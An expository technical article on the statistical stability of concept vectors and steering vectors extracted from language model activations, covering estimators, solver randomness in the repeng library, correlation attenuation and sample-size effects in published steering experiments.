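# How much probing results change between vector-extraction runs

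## What a concept vector is and where chance enters its extraction

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as happiness, honesty or refusal. Most language models today are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds information drawn from the rest of the text. This list, as it passes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *An introduction to representation engineering* defines a concept vector as a linear direction in these activations related to a concept, a type of behaviour or a function. Researchers call the vector a linear probe when they score texts along it, and a steering vector when they add it to the activations to push the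 model's output towards the concept.

The practice rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, that some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers but finds plenty of evidence for the weak one. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular concept has a usable direction. One common test is to score a set of items along the vector and correlate the scores with something else, such as human ratings or the model's own reports. The published correlation depends on the vector, which depends on the texts and settings used to extract it and sometimes on an unintended random draw.

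### From texts to a correlation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents happiness in a way that matches human judgment. She collects 200 short texts about happiness and 200 about sadness. She runs each one through the model, records the residual stream at a single layer and averages it over the tokens of the text, which leaves one activation vector $a$ per text. Then she averages the happy texts, averages the sad texts and subtracts:

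$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^{-}$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activation vector of the $i$-th happy text, $a_j^{-}$ is that of the $j$-th sad text, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of happy and sad texts. $v$ is called the difference-of-means vector. Studies that cover many concepts often subtract the mean activation over all the concepts instead of the mean for an opposite concept.

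Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) use a paired form of the same estimator in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They run each question twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that does not, and record the activation at the answer token each time. They then average the differences between the paired activations. Because each question has one answer of each kind, this average equals the difference between the two average activations.

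To score a new text with activation $a$, the researcher projects it onto the vector:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, a happy mean of (3, 1) and a sad mean of (1, 1) give $v = (2, 0)$. A new text with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, and its second coordinate has no effect on the score.

Finally she takes $n$ new texts that people have rated for happiness and correlates the scores $s_i$ with the ratings $h_i$. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

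$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings agree. If four texts score 1, 2, 3 and 10 and their ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.89.

Changing the length of $v$ affects neither correlation, and reversing $v$ only flips their signs. Cosine similarity, $v \cdot v' / (\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert v'\rVert)$, is therefore the natural way to compare two extractions, since it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

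### Two other estimators

Subtracting means is the simplest way to get from activations to a direction. A logistic probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is happy,

$$P(\text{happy} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

and whose weights $w$ serve as the concept vector. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L(w,b) = \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

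where $y_i$ is +1 for a happy text and −1 for a sad one. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is $\lambda$. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* applies a variant: it trains the classifier on the differences within contrastive pairs and takes the weights as the direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences $d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$ within pairs, with mean $\bar d$, the first principal component is

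$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \sum_i \bigl(u\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\bigr)^2$$

The popular Python library repeng uses this method to make steering vectors, and its author, vgel, describes the procedure in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*. Each pair of prompts has one telling the model to act extremely happy and one telling it to act extremely sad, both followed by the same short sentence opening. The library collects the activation at the last token, subtracts within each pair, and runs a one-component PCA at every layer. PCA leaves the vector's sign arbitrary ($u$ and $-u$ fit equally well), so somebody has to orient the vector before the sign of any correlation computed from it is meaningful.

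PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean difference $\bar d$, and with some contrasts this removes the concept. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad describes a case in which the positive prompt stays fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") while the negative prompt runs through a list of baseline words. Each difference is then $a^{+} - a_i^{-}$ and the mean difference is $a^{+} - \bar a^{-}$, so centring leaves $-(a_i^{-} - \bar a^{-})$, which is only the variation among the baseline words. Consistent with this, bamdad found that at every layer the extracted vector had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negatives alone. Splitting the data in half and comparing the halves gave a stability of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 for this vector and about 0.98 for a difference of means on the same data. bamdad limits the criticism to contrasts with a constant positive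 prompt. When both prompts vary, as in vgel's design, the differences can still vary along the concept, because some sentence openings bring it out more strongly than others.

No chance is needed for that failure, and an exact solver would reproduce it every time.

### Which steps involve chance

An extraction run is one pass from generating or sampling the examples to the finished vector. Its recipe is everything that is not random: the prompts, the contrast, the token position, the layer, the estimator, any clean-up of the vector, and the numerical precision. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws. Setting a seed makes a run repeatable if the seed controls every source of chance in the run.

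Chance can enter through the texts used to extract the vector, which many researchers generate with a language model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random (sampling). Sampling with a new seed produces a new corpus and therefore a new vector. Greedy decoding avoids this but yields only one text per prompt, so generating 200 different stories from a single prompt requires sampling. Reusing a corpus that people wrote, or one that another team generated and published, involves no random draw, although a different corpus would still have given a different vector.

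Subsampling also introduces chance. For example, a researcher with 1,000 labelled texts might extract the vector from a random 250 of them. The choice of texts matters less as the sample grows. Braun and colleagues found that its effect was large with 5 to 30 examples and negligible with 200 to 500.

The split into training and test data determines which texts are used to compute the vector and which texts the researcher scores and correlates afterwards. If she re-splits the data ten times and the correlation changes, part of the change comes from the vector and part from the different test texts. To measure the vector's part alone, she has to keep the test texts the same.

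Once the texts are settled, running the model over them involves no random draw. Results can still differ slightly because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time and so round differently. For model training, NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* warns that gradients can differ slightly between runs even with a fixed seed. PyTorch, the software library used for much of this work, has a setting that enforces deterministic algorithms where they exist.

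A difference-of-means estimator adds no randomness when the texts are fixed, because it only subtracts one average from another, and the order of the texts doesn't matter. A researcher who reruns it on the same 400 texts with ten seeds will get the same vector ten times, apart from rounding. This agreement isn't evidence that the vector is stable, because the procedure couldn't have produced different vectors. To test stability, she has to draw new texts.

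Regularised logistic regression reaches the same $w$ whenever training runs to the end on the same data, even though software often starts it from random weights or shuffles the examples during training. The regularisation term makes the loss $L$ strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. If two different settings of the weights both reached the minimum, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss, which is a contradiction. A seed can therefore change the probe only through the data it receives or through training that stops early.

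Without the penalty, this guarantee often fails. Activations have thousands of dimensions and a typical training set has a few hundred texts, so some direction will nearly always separate the two classes perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum, so the vector depends on when training stopped and, to some degree, on where it began. A paper that reports a spread over probe seeds should therefore also report the penalty and the stopping rule. The spread reflects resampled data if the penalty was on and training converged, but otherwise it may reflect incomplete training.

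Calculating the final correlation adds no randomness. However, if the second variable is the model's self-reports and the software samples those answers, a new seed produces new reports even when the vector stays the same.

### A random draw inside the repeng solver

Unlike a difference of means, a principal component requires a numerical solver, and some solvers draw random numbers. The simplest is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies an arbitrary starting vector by the data's covariance matrix. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the direction of greatest variance more than the rest. One library with its source code on docs.rs starts from a random unit vector.

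The starting point matters more when the second-strongest direction is nearly as strong as the first. The two largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, measure the spread of the data along the first and second components. Each multiplication shrinks the second component, relative to the first, by the factor $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. If $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ is 0.5, four rounds reduce the second component's relative share to 1/256 of its initial value. If it is 0.95, about two thirds of that share remains after four rounds, so the result still depends a good deal on the random start.

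The same weakness explains a fault that bamdad reports in repeng. The library's training function calls the PCA routine of scikit-learn, a standard Python package for machine learning, with the solver set to "auto" and no seed. According to bamdad, "auto" selects a randomised solver for the hidden widths usual in transformers, so the same model, prompts and activations give a different vector on every run. The fault is hard to notice with strong concepts because their top direction comes out nearly the same each time. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, and 0.52 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees.

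The documentation of scikit-learn's *PCA* supports the mechanism. The "auto" policy picks the randomised method when the data are "larger than 500x500" and the user asks for fewer components than 80 per cent of the smaller dimension. Repeatable results from that method require an integer in the `random_state` argument. bamdad mentions only a hidden width above 500, but the documentation's wording may mean that the number of pairs must also exceed 500. vgel's example probably meets that condition too, because it cuts about 300 factual statements off at every possible length. bamdad's post is the only source for the cosine figures, and it doesn't identify the concepts or the model behind them.

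The fault affected the default method, which most users would use. Safety CLI's *Repeng*, a copy of the library's changelog, records that PCA on differences remained the default when version 0.3.1 added an alternative. bamdad reports filing the problem as issue 78, with a demonstration that needs no language model, and proposing a one-line fix that switches to the exact solver.

Passing a fixed integer as the seed would also have made the runs agree, but only the exact solver returns the true first component. A fixed seed reproduces the same approximation error every time, which removes the disagreement between runs, the only sign that could have revealed the problem. Anyone who suspects a solver can test it easily by extracting vectors from identical activations under two different seeds and checking their cosine similarity.

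### Three sources of variation in one correlation

Run-to-run spread is how much a result varies between extraction runs that differ only in seed. For example, a researcher might have a model write 200 new happy and 200 new sad texts from the same prompts, extract the vector again at the same layer, and get a different correlation with the same human ratings.

Differences between extraction recipes come from researchers' choices, so averaging over seeds does not remove them. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors from the same training samples using seven prompt types, and the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

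Item sampling error comes from the limited number of items in the correlation. A study that correlates over 45 emotion words would have found a somewhat different correlation with 45 other words, even with the same vector. Repeating the extraction and testing on the same 45 words does not reduce that uncertainty.

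## How a small error in the vector changes a correlation

Two extraction runs rarely produce exactly the same vector. How much a correlation changes depends on the direction of the difference between the vectors as well as its size, because a language model's activations vary far more along some directions than others.

### The correlation as a function of the vector

Let $a$ be the activation vector of a text and $y$ the quantity that the researcher compares the scores with, such as a human rating. The score is $v \cdot a$, since dividing by the length of $v$ makes no difference to a correlation. Its covariance with $y$ is $v \cdot c$, where $c$ lists the covariance of each activation coordinate with $y$. Its variance is $v^{\top}\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates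 elsewhere. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$r(v) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\mathrm{sd}(y)\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

An error in $v$ along a direction unrelated to $y$ leaves the numerator as it was and adds to the denominator.

If the activations have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $\Sigma$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix and the formula reduces to

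$$r(v) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\sigma\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}\,\cos\theta = r_{\max}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$. Only the angle matters here, and small angles cost almost nothing. If the best possible correlation is 0.80, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to $c$ still gets 0.796.

With unequal variances the best vector is $\Sigma^{-1}c$, and a small error in it can greatly reduce the correlation. Take two dimensions with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, and let $y$ correlate at 0.80 with the second axis and not at all with the first. With $\mathrm{sd}(y) = 1$ this means $c = (0, 0.8)$, and the right vector is $(0, 1)$. A vector tilted 5.7 degrees from it, $v = (0.0999, 0.995)$, still has a cosine of 0.995 with it. The numerator of the correlation is then 0.796. The variance of the scores is $100 \times 0.00998 + 1 \times 0.990 = 1.988$, about half of which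 comes from the first axis. Its square root is 1.410, so the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.56.

If the variance along the irrelevant axis is $q$ times the variance along the relevant one, the correlation is $0.80/\sqrt{1 + q\tan^2\theta}$. The drop in correlation becomes serious once $\tan\theta$ approaches $1/\sqrt{q}$, which is 0.1 in the example.

| Cosine to the right vector | Angle | Correlation, equal variances | Correlation, variances 100 and 1 |
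|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Suppose two runs tilt the vector by 5.7 degrees in opposite directions. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of −0.004 with each other, because the contributions of the two axes to their covariance, −0.998 and 0.990, almost cancel. A researcher who checked only the cosine similarity between the two vectors (0.98) and the correlation of each with $y$ (0.56 for both) would conclude that the extraction was stable.

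### How unequal the variances are in real models

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) collected residual stream vectors from six models, scaled each vector to length one and ran a principal component analysis. Thirty components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variance. If the variance had been equal across roughly 5,000 dimensions, they would have accounted for 0.6 per cent.

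A concept need not lie along the directions with the most variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares, at layer 25, the variance along a direction that separates true from false statements with the variance along the strongest direction perpendicular to it. The perpendicular direction had 32 to 57 times as much variance in three of five tasks, and 1.7 and 0.6 times as much in the other two. At a ratio of 57, tilting the truth vector straight towards the perpendicular direction until its cosine with the original vector is 0.995 would lower a correlation of 0.80 to 0.64. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the direction behind a model's choice of the next token is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and still at 73 to 82 degrees to them in the last layer.

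The 100-to-1 example exaggerates, though not wildly. It assumes that the error points in the worst direction, and whether real errors do depends on where they come from.

### How far a finite sample tilts a difference of means

A researcher can predict the size of the sampling error in a difference of means. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two class means, $d$ its length, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of the activations within a class, assumed to be the same for both classes. The average of $n$ texts differs from the true class mean by a random error with covariance $\Sigma_w/n$. Subtracting one class average from the other adds the covariances of their errors, so the extracted vector is $\hat v = \delta + e$, where $e$ has covariance $2\Sigma_w/n$ and an expected squared length of $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)/n$. Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)$ is the sum of the variances over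 all coordinates.

With thousands of dimensions, and variance spread over many of them, $e$ is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$. By Pythagoras the squared length of $\hat v$ is then about $d^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)/n$, and

$$\cos(\hat v, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)}{n\,d^2}}}$$

Two independent runs have unrelated errors, so their dot product is about $d^2$ and the cosine between them is the square of each run's cosine to the true vector, which is the vector an unlimited sample would give. If $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)/d^2$ is 10, a run with 100 texts per class has a cosine of 0.91 to the true vector, and a run with 250 has 0.96. Two runs with 100 texts per class have a cosine of only 0.83 with each other. Nobody can observe the true vector, but a researcher who finds a cosine of 0.83 between two runs can take the square root and infer that each has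 a cosine of about 0.91 to the true vector.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the same relation for two halves of one sample and checks it by simulation in eleven settings, with a largest error of 0.0015. Varshney also measured the inputs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts at six layers. Halves of 128 prompts per class agreed at 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the prediction. Varshney describes this range as the agreement between two independent runs, but it applies only to the half samples. Two runs with all 256 prompts per class should reach 0.989 to 0.997.

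Varshney's measurements imply values of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)/d^2$ between 0.4 and 1.4, well below the 10 used above. Even at 1.4, 100 texts per class bring the cosine to 0.99. However, these measurements come from one model and one pair of datasets, and harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart. A fainter concept has a smaller $d$, and halving $d$ quadruples the number of texts needed for the same cosine.

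Estimating $d$ from the length of the extracted vector requires a correction, because the length includes noise. In a simulation by Varshney with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts per class, true distances of 3.0 and 0.5 (in standard deviations of one coordinate) were measured as 5.00 and 4.03. Subtracting the expected noise, $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)/n$, from the squared length gave 2.99 and 0.44. Without the correction, a weak concept would seem well separated and its vector would seem accurate.

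*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses a signal-to-noise ratio that equals $d^2/(2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w))$ when the classes have equal covariance. The predicted cosine is then $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/(n \cdot \mathrm{SNR})}$. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and many interfering ones, and extracted a vector from 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. The ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the extracted vector and the known direction. In six real models and 38 datasets, where the true direction is unknown, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model's answers responded to steering. This second correlation is indirect support at best, since a concept with a large $d$ might be easier to steer for other reasons.

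Other estimators behave similarly as the sample grows. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied vectors that separate a fixed set of concept examples from $N$ random ones. They proved that the variance of the vector falls as $1/N$ for regularised logistic regression, support vector machines and differences of means, and found roughly that rate in images, tables, text and image-text models. But a popular statistic computed from the vectors often stopped improving. This statistic is the share of inputs for which a step along the vector raises the model's score for a given class. When the change in score was close to zero, its sign kept switching however accurate the vector became. A Pearson correlation has no such threshold and stabilises as the vector does.

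### Where the sampling error points

The covariance of the error is $2\Sigma_w/n$, so the error is largest along the directions in which the training texts vary most. If the scored items vary along the same directions, these are also the directions in which error adds most to the denominator of $r(v)$.

If the class means in the two-dimensional example are 10 apart on the second axis, where the standard deviation is 1, and each class has 200 texts, the vector's error along the first axis has variance $2 \times 100/200 = 1$. A typical error of 1 against a length of 10 tilts the vector by 5.7 degrees, the tilt that lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.56. The tilted vector still separates the two classes by about seven standard deviations and classifies nearly every text correctly, so the drop in correlation can't be detected from its accuracy. The size of the error varies between runs, staying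 below 0.2 in about one run in six, which keeps the correlation above 0.78, and exceeding 2 in about one in twenty, which lowers the correlation below 0.36.

With many noisy directions instead of one, the errors even out and the correlation falls by about the same amount in every run. With equal variances, the ratio of 10 from above, 100 texts per class and a best possible correlation of 0.80, each run gives about $0.91 \times 0.80 = 0.73$. Over several thousand items, the runs would differ by less than 0.01, so comparing them would not reveal that noise had lowered them all. Over 45 items, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.04, because in a small set the noisy part of the scores correlates with the ratings by chance, differently in each run. The spread between runs therefore depends partly on the number of items, even though it is a separate source of variation from item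 sampling error.

### Attenuation and the average of several runs

Psychologists have dealt with noisy scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman published a formula for the way measurement error weakens a correlation. Suppose each score is a stable part plus an error unrelated to everything else. The error adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with $y$. If $R_x$ is the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that repeats from run to run, and $R_y$ is the reliability of the target, then

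$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

To estimate $R_x$, the researcher scores the same items with vectors from two independent runs and correlates the two sets of scores. The cosine between the vectors can replace this correlation only if the variances are equal. In the example with mirrored tilts, the cosine was 0.98 but the correlation was almost zero.

Averaging the scores from $k$ runs divides the error variance by $k$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

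$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.70, the average of five runs has a reliability of $3.5/3.8 = 0.92$. If the target is free of error and the true correlation is 0.80, the expected correlation is $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.70} = 0.67$ with one run and 0.77 with the five-run average.

This gain requires averaging the scores before computing the correlation. Averaging five separate correlations gives a steadier number, but it is still near 0.67 because each one contains the full noise of a single run.

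For a difference of means, combining five runs of 100 texts per class is equivalent to doing one run with 500 texts per class. With equal variances and the ratio of 10, one run has a reliability of 0.83, which is the between-run cosine. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for five runs combined, and the sample-size formula gives the same value for a single run with $n = 500$.

### When a correction for noise is safe

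Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ reverses the attenuation formula, so an observed 0.67 with a reliability of 0.70 would become 0.80 again. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) examined when this correction works for numbers computed from trained models. They took two difficulty scores for training images in 100 classes, averaged each score over two training seeds, and correlated the scores within each class. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and in 70 of the 100 classes the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude, which is impossible.

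Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the corrected correlation has infinite expected squared error even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds. An estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by it produces enormous values. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) clips such values to 1, but this is a weak fix. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 items, three seeds, a true correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.2 for both measurements, the clipped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

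Their rule corrects only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by the upper end of each reliability's confidence range. In the same simulations, the rule made no correction in 87 per cent of runs and did no better than leaving the correlation alone. With 500 items, it cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048. The problem arises only when reliability is low. At a reliability of 0.8, even with 50 items, the plain formula performed as well as versions with clipping or a minimum reliability. A vector extracted from several hundred texts may well be reliable enough to avoid this problem, but the researcher has to measure that for her own items.

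*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) applies a simpler screen to measurements of individual model components. It labels an effect unresolvable if its reliability is below 0.3. A small correlation involving such an effect is not evidence that there is no association. The paper also treats its corrected values only as diagnostics, because it computes the observed correlation from the full data but the reliabilities from halves of the data. A correct calculation would use reliabilities for the same number of runs as the correlation.

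Even with a good estimate of reliability, a corrected correlation can be wrong if the errors in the two measurements are related. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) states that its correction requires independent errors, and that the formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of the two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run, and in a simulation an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided this problem by taking the two scores from different seeds. The same problem can arise between two concept vectors from one corpus if the researcher subtracts the same overall mean from both, because any error in that mean enters both vectors.

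Some researchers correct only for noise in the human data. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) correlates text scores with clinical scales for depression and anxiety, and divides the correlation by the square root of the clinical scale's reliability alone. The reliability of the computed scores is uncertain, so correcting for it too could inflate the result. This cautious approach does not correct for any weakening of the correlation due to the vector.

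### Errors that every run repeats

Both of Spearman's formulas count anything that repeats between runs as signal. Suppose the scores consist of the concept, an unwanted component that the recipe always adds, and random error. Averaging over runs removes the random error but keeps the unwanted component, so the reliability approaches 1 even though the vector still measures a mixture of the concept and the unwanted component.

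*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for six aspects of a model's awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is under evaluation, by comparing activations with and without a change to the prompt. The difference-of-means vectors for all six lay close to a single direction, which the paper interprets as a signal that someone had modified the prompt. Classifiers trained on the same contrasts gave nearly perpendicular directions, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.05 in one model. The shared signal would probably recur with every new seed, so ten difference-of-means runs could agree closely on a vector that mostly reflects the prompt change.

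An error that repeats in every run can make the correlation too low or too high. If the unwanted component is unrelated to the ratings, the correlation stays too low no matter how many runs the researcher averages. If happy texts are longer than sad ones and people rate longer texts as happier, a component that tracks length makes the correlation too high. Dividing by a reliability cannot correct this, because division only rescales the estimate, and the bias is an added term. The researcher can detect such an error only by extracting the vector with a different recipe.

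### Why more seeds cannot replace more items

Ronald Fisher's transformation gives a way to estimate item sampling error. The transformed correlation $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ has an approximately normal sampling distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m-3}$, where $m$ is the number of items. For $r = 0.72$ over 45 items, such as emotion words, $z$ is 0.908 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{42} = 0.154$. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from 0.605 to 1.210, which corresponds to correlations from 0.54 to 0.84. This assumes that the items are independent draws from a larger population and that scores and ratings are roughly normal. A list with many near-synonyms contains less information than its length suggests, so the real uncertainty is larger.

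The standard error depends on the number of items, not the number of seeds, so a hundred runs over the same 45 words would leave it at 0.154. Averaging the scores across runs can still raise $r$ by reducing attenuation, which moves the interval and makes it somewhat shorter on the correlation scale. But even if an error-free vector gave a correlation of 0.80 over 45 items, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.89. Roughly halving the width of the interval around 0.72, so that it runs from 0.64 to 0.79, takes about 170 items.

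Pooling the runs can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Ten runs over 45 words produce 450 pairs of score and rating, and entering $m = 450$ into Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.67 to 0.76. That interval is too narrow because the 450 pairs contain only 45 different words, and each word has the same human rating in all ten runs.

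## Steering vectors re-estimated from different samples

Braun measured how quickly a steering vector stabilises as the number of examples grows. The experiment used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, with each dataset about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun computed the vectors with the paired difference of means described earlier, in which each question gives one pair of activations. The activations came from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

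### Subsets compared with a 500-pair reference

For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 subsets of each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and used 250 in the later experiments.

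The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the agreement. A subset of 150 supplies 30 per cent of the reference, and a "subset" of all 500 would match it perfectly however noisy the data were. If the draws are without replacement, the overlap shrinks the error variance by a factor of $1 - n/500$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the subset. The reasoning behind the sample-size formula in the previous section then gives

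$$\cos(\hat v_n, \hat v_{500}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \left(1-\dfrac{n}{500}\right)\dfrac{T}{n}}}$$

where $T$ is the variance of the paired differences, summed over all coordinates and divided by the squared length of the reference vector. A dataset that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs has a $T$ of about 23. From $T$, after a small correction for the noise in the reference itself, one can estimate how well vectors from separate samples would agree.

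| Pairs | Cosine to the 500-pair reference | Implied cosine to the vector from an unlimited sample | Implied cosine between two separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

These are borderline cases, and most of Braun's datasets did better. Still, two researchers who each collected 100 new pairs for a borderline dataset would get vectors about 40 degrees apart. Even if the variance were equal in every direction, a cosine of 0.87 to the unlimited-sample vector would lower the correlation from a best possible 0.80 to 0.70.

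Braun and colleagues report agreement above 0.99 between vectors estimated from 200 to 500 pairs. Under the formula, a dataset with agreement of 0.95 at 150 pairs would need about 350 of the 500 pairs to reach 0.99. Their figure can therefore hold only for datasets whose vectors converge faster, or for samples that share most of their pairs.

### Agreement among pairs and the success of steering

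How fast a vector converges depends on how well the individual differences agree in direction. Braun measured this agreement as the mean cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector, which is their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it rises if they conflict, because they partly cancel and shorten the mean. The ratio was around 2 in the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 in those where it worked worst.

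The lengths vary fairly little within a dataset, so a ratio $R$ implies an average cosine of about $1/R$ and a $T$ of about $R^2 - 1$. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5 and a $T$ of 3, while a ratio of 4 means 0.25 and 15. With ten pairs, the formula predicts cosines to the reference of 0.88 and 0.64 for these two ratios. Braun ran a second convergence test with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs and found that the more steerable datasets converged faster. The test adds little independent evidence, because by this formula fast convergence follows from high agreement.

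Braun also found a link between agreement and steering that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. Braun added each vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how far this raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half, as it might be for a vector unrelated to the behaviour. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction, and both rank correlations were statistically significant.

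More pairs would probably not fix steering on the datasets where it works badly. At a ratio of 4, a vector from 250 pairs already has a cosine of about 0.97 with the vector an unlimited sample would give, but that vector's direction fits the individual questions poorly.

Comparing prompt types shows even more clearly that stable vectors don't necessarily steer better. Some of Braun's prompts leave the answer blank and include an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors from these prompts converged fastest, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95. The differences within pairs may agree largely because every pair in a dataset contains the same two contrasting instructions. No prompt type steered clearly better than the others, but Braun tested all the vectors on a single question format, which may have favoured vectors extracted with that format.

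Braun does not claim that agreement causes good steering. Both could result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. All the experiments use one model and one steering method.

### Smaller checks on newer methods

Several newer methods build the vector from selected components of the activations, and the selection can change when the examples do. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It links features in successive layers that are active on the same text, point in similar directions and occur together more often in the target prompts than in the contrast prompts. It then keeps the 30 best links and averages the directions of the features they connect at each layer.

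To test stability, Saadatinia and colleagues redrew both sets of prompts with two seeds on the model Gemma-2-2B.

| Agreement between the two runs | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors, averaged over layers | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Overlap of the selected edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |

The overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both runs. With 30 edges per run, the values correspond to 26 shared edges for toxicity and 22 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the vectors' higher agreement to averaging over features. Edge overlap is a poor predictor of vector agreement, since sycophancy had the lower overlap but the higher cosine.

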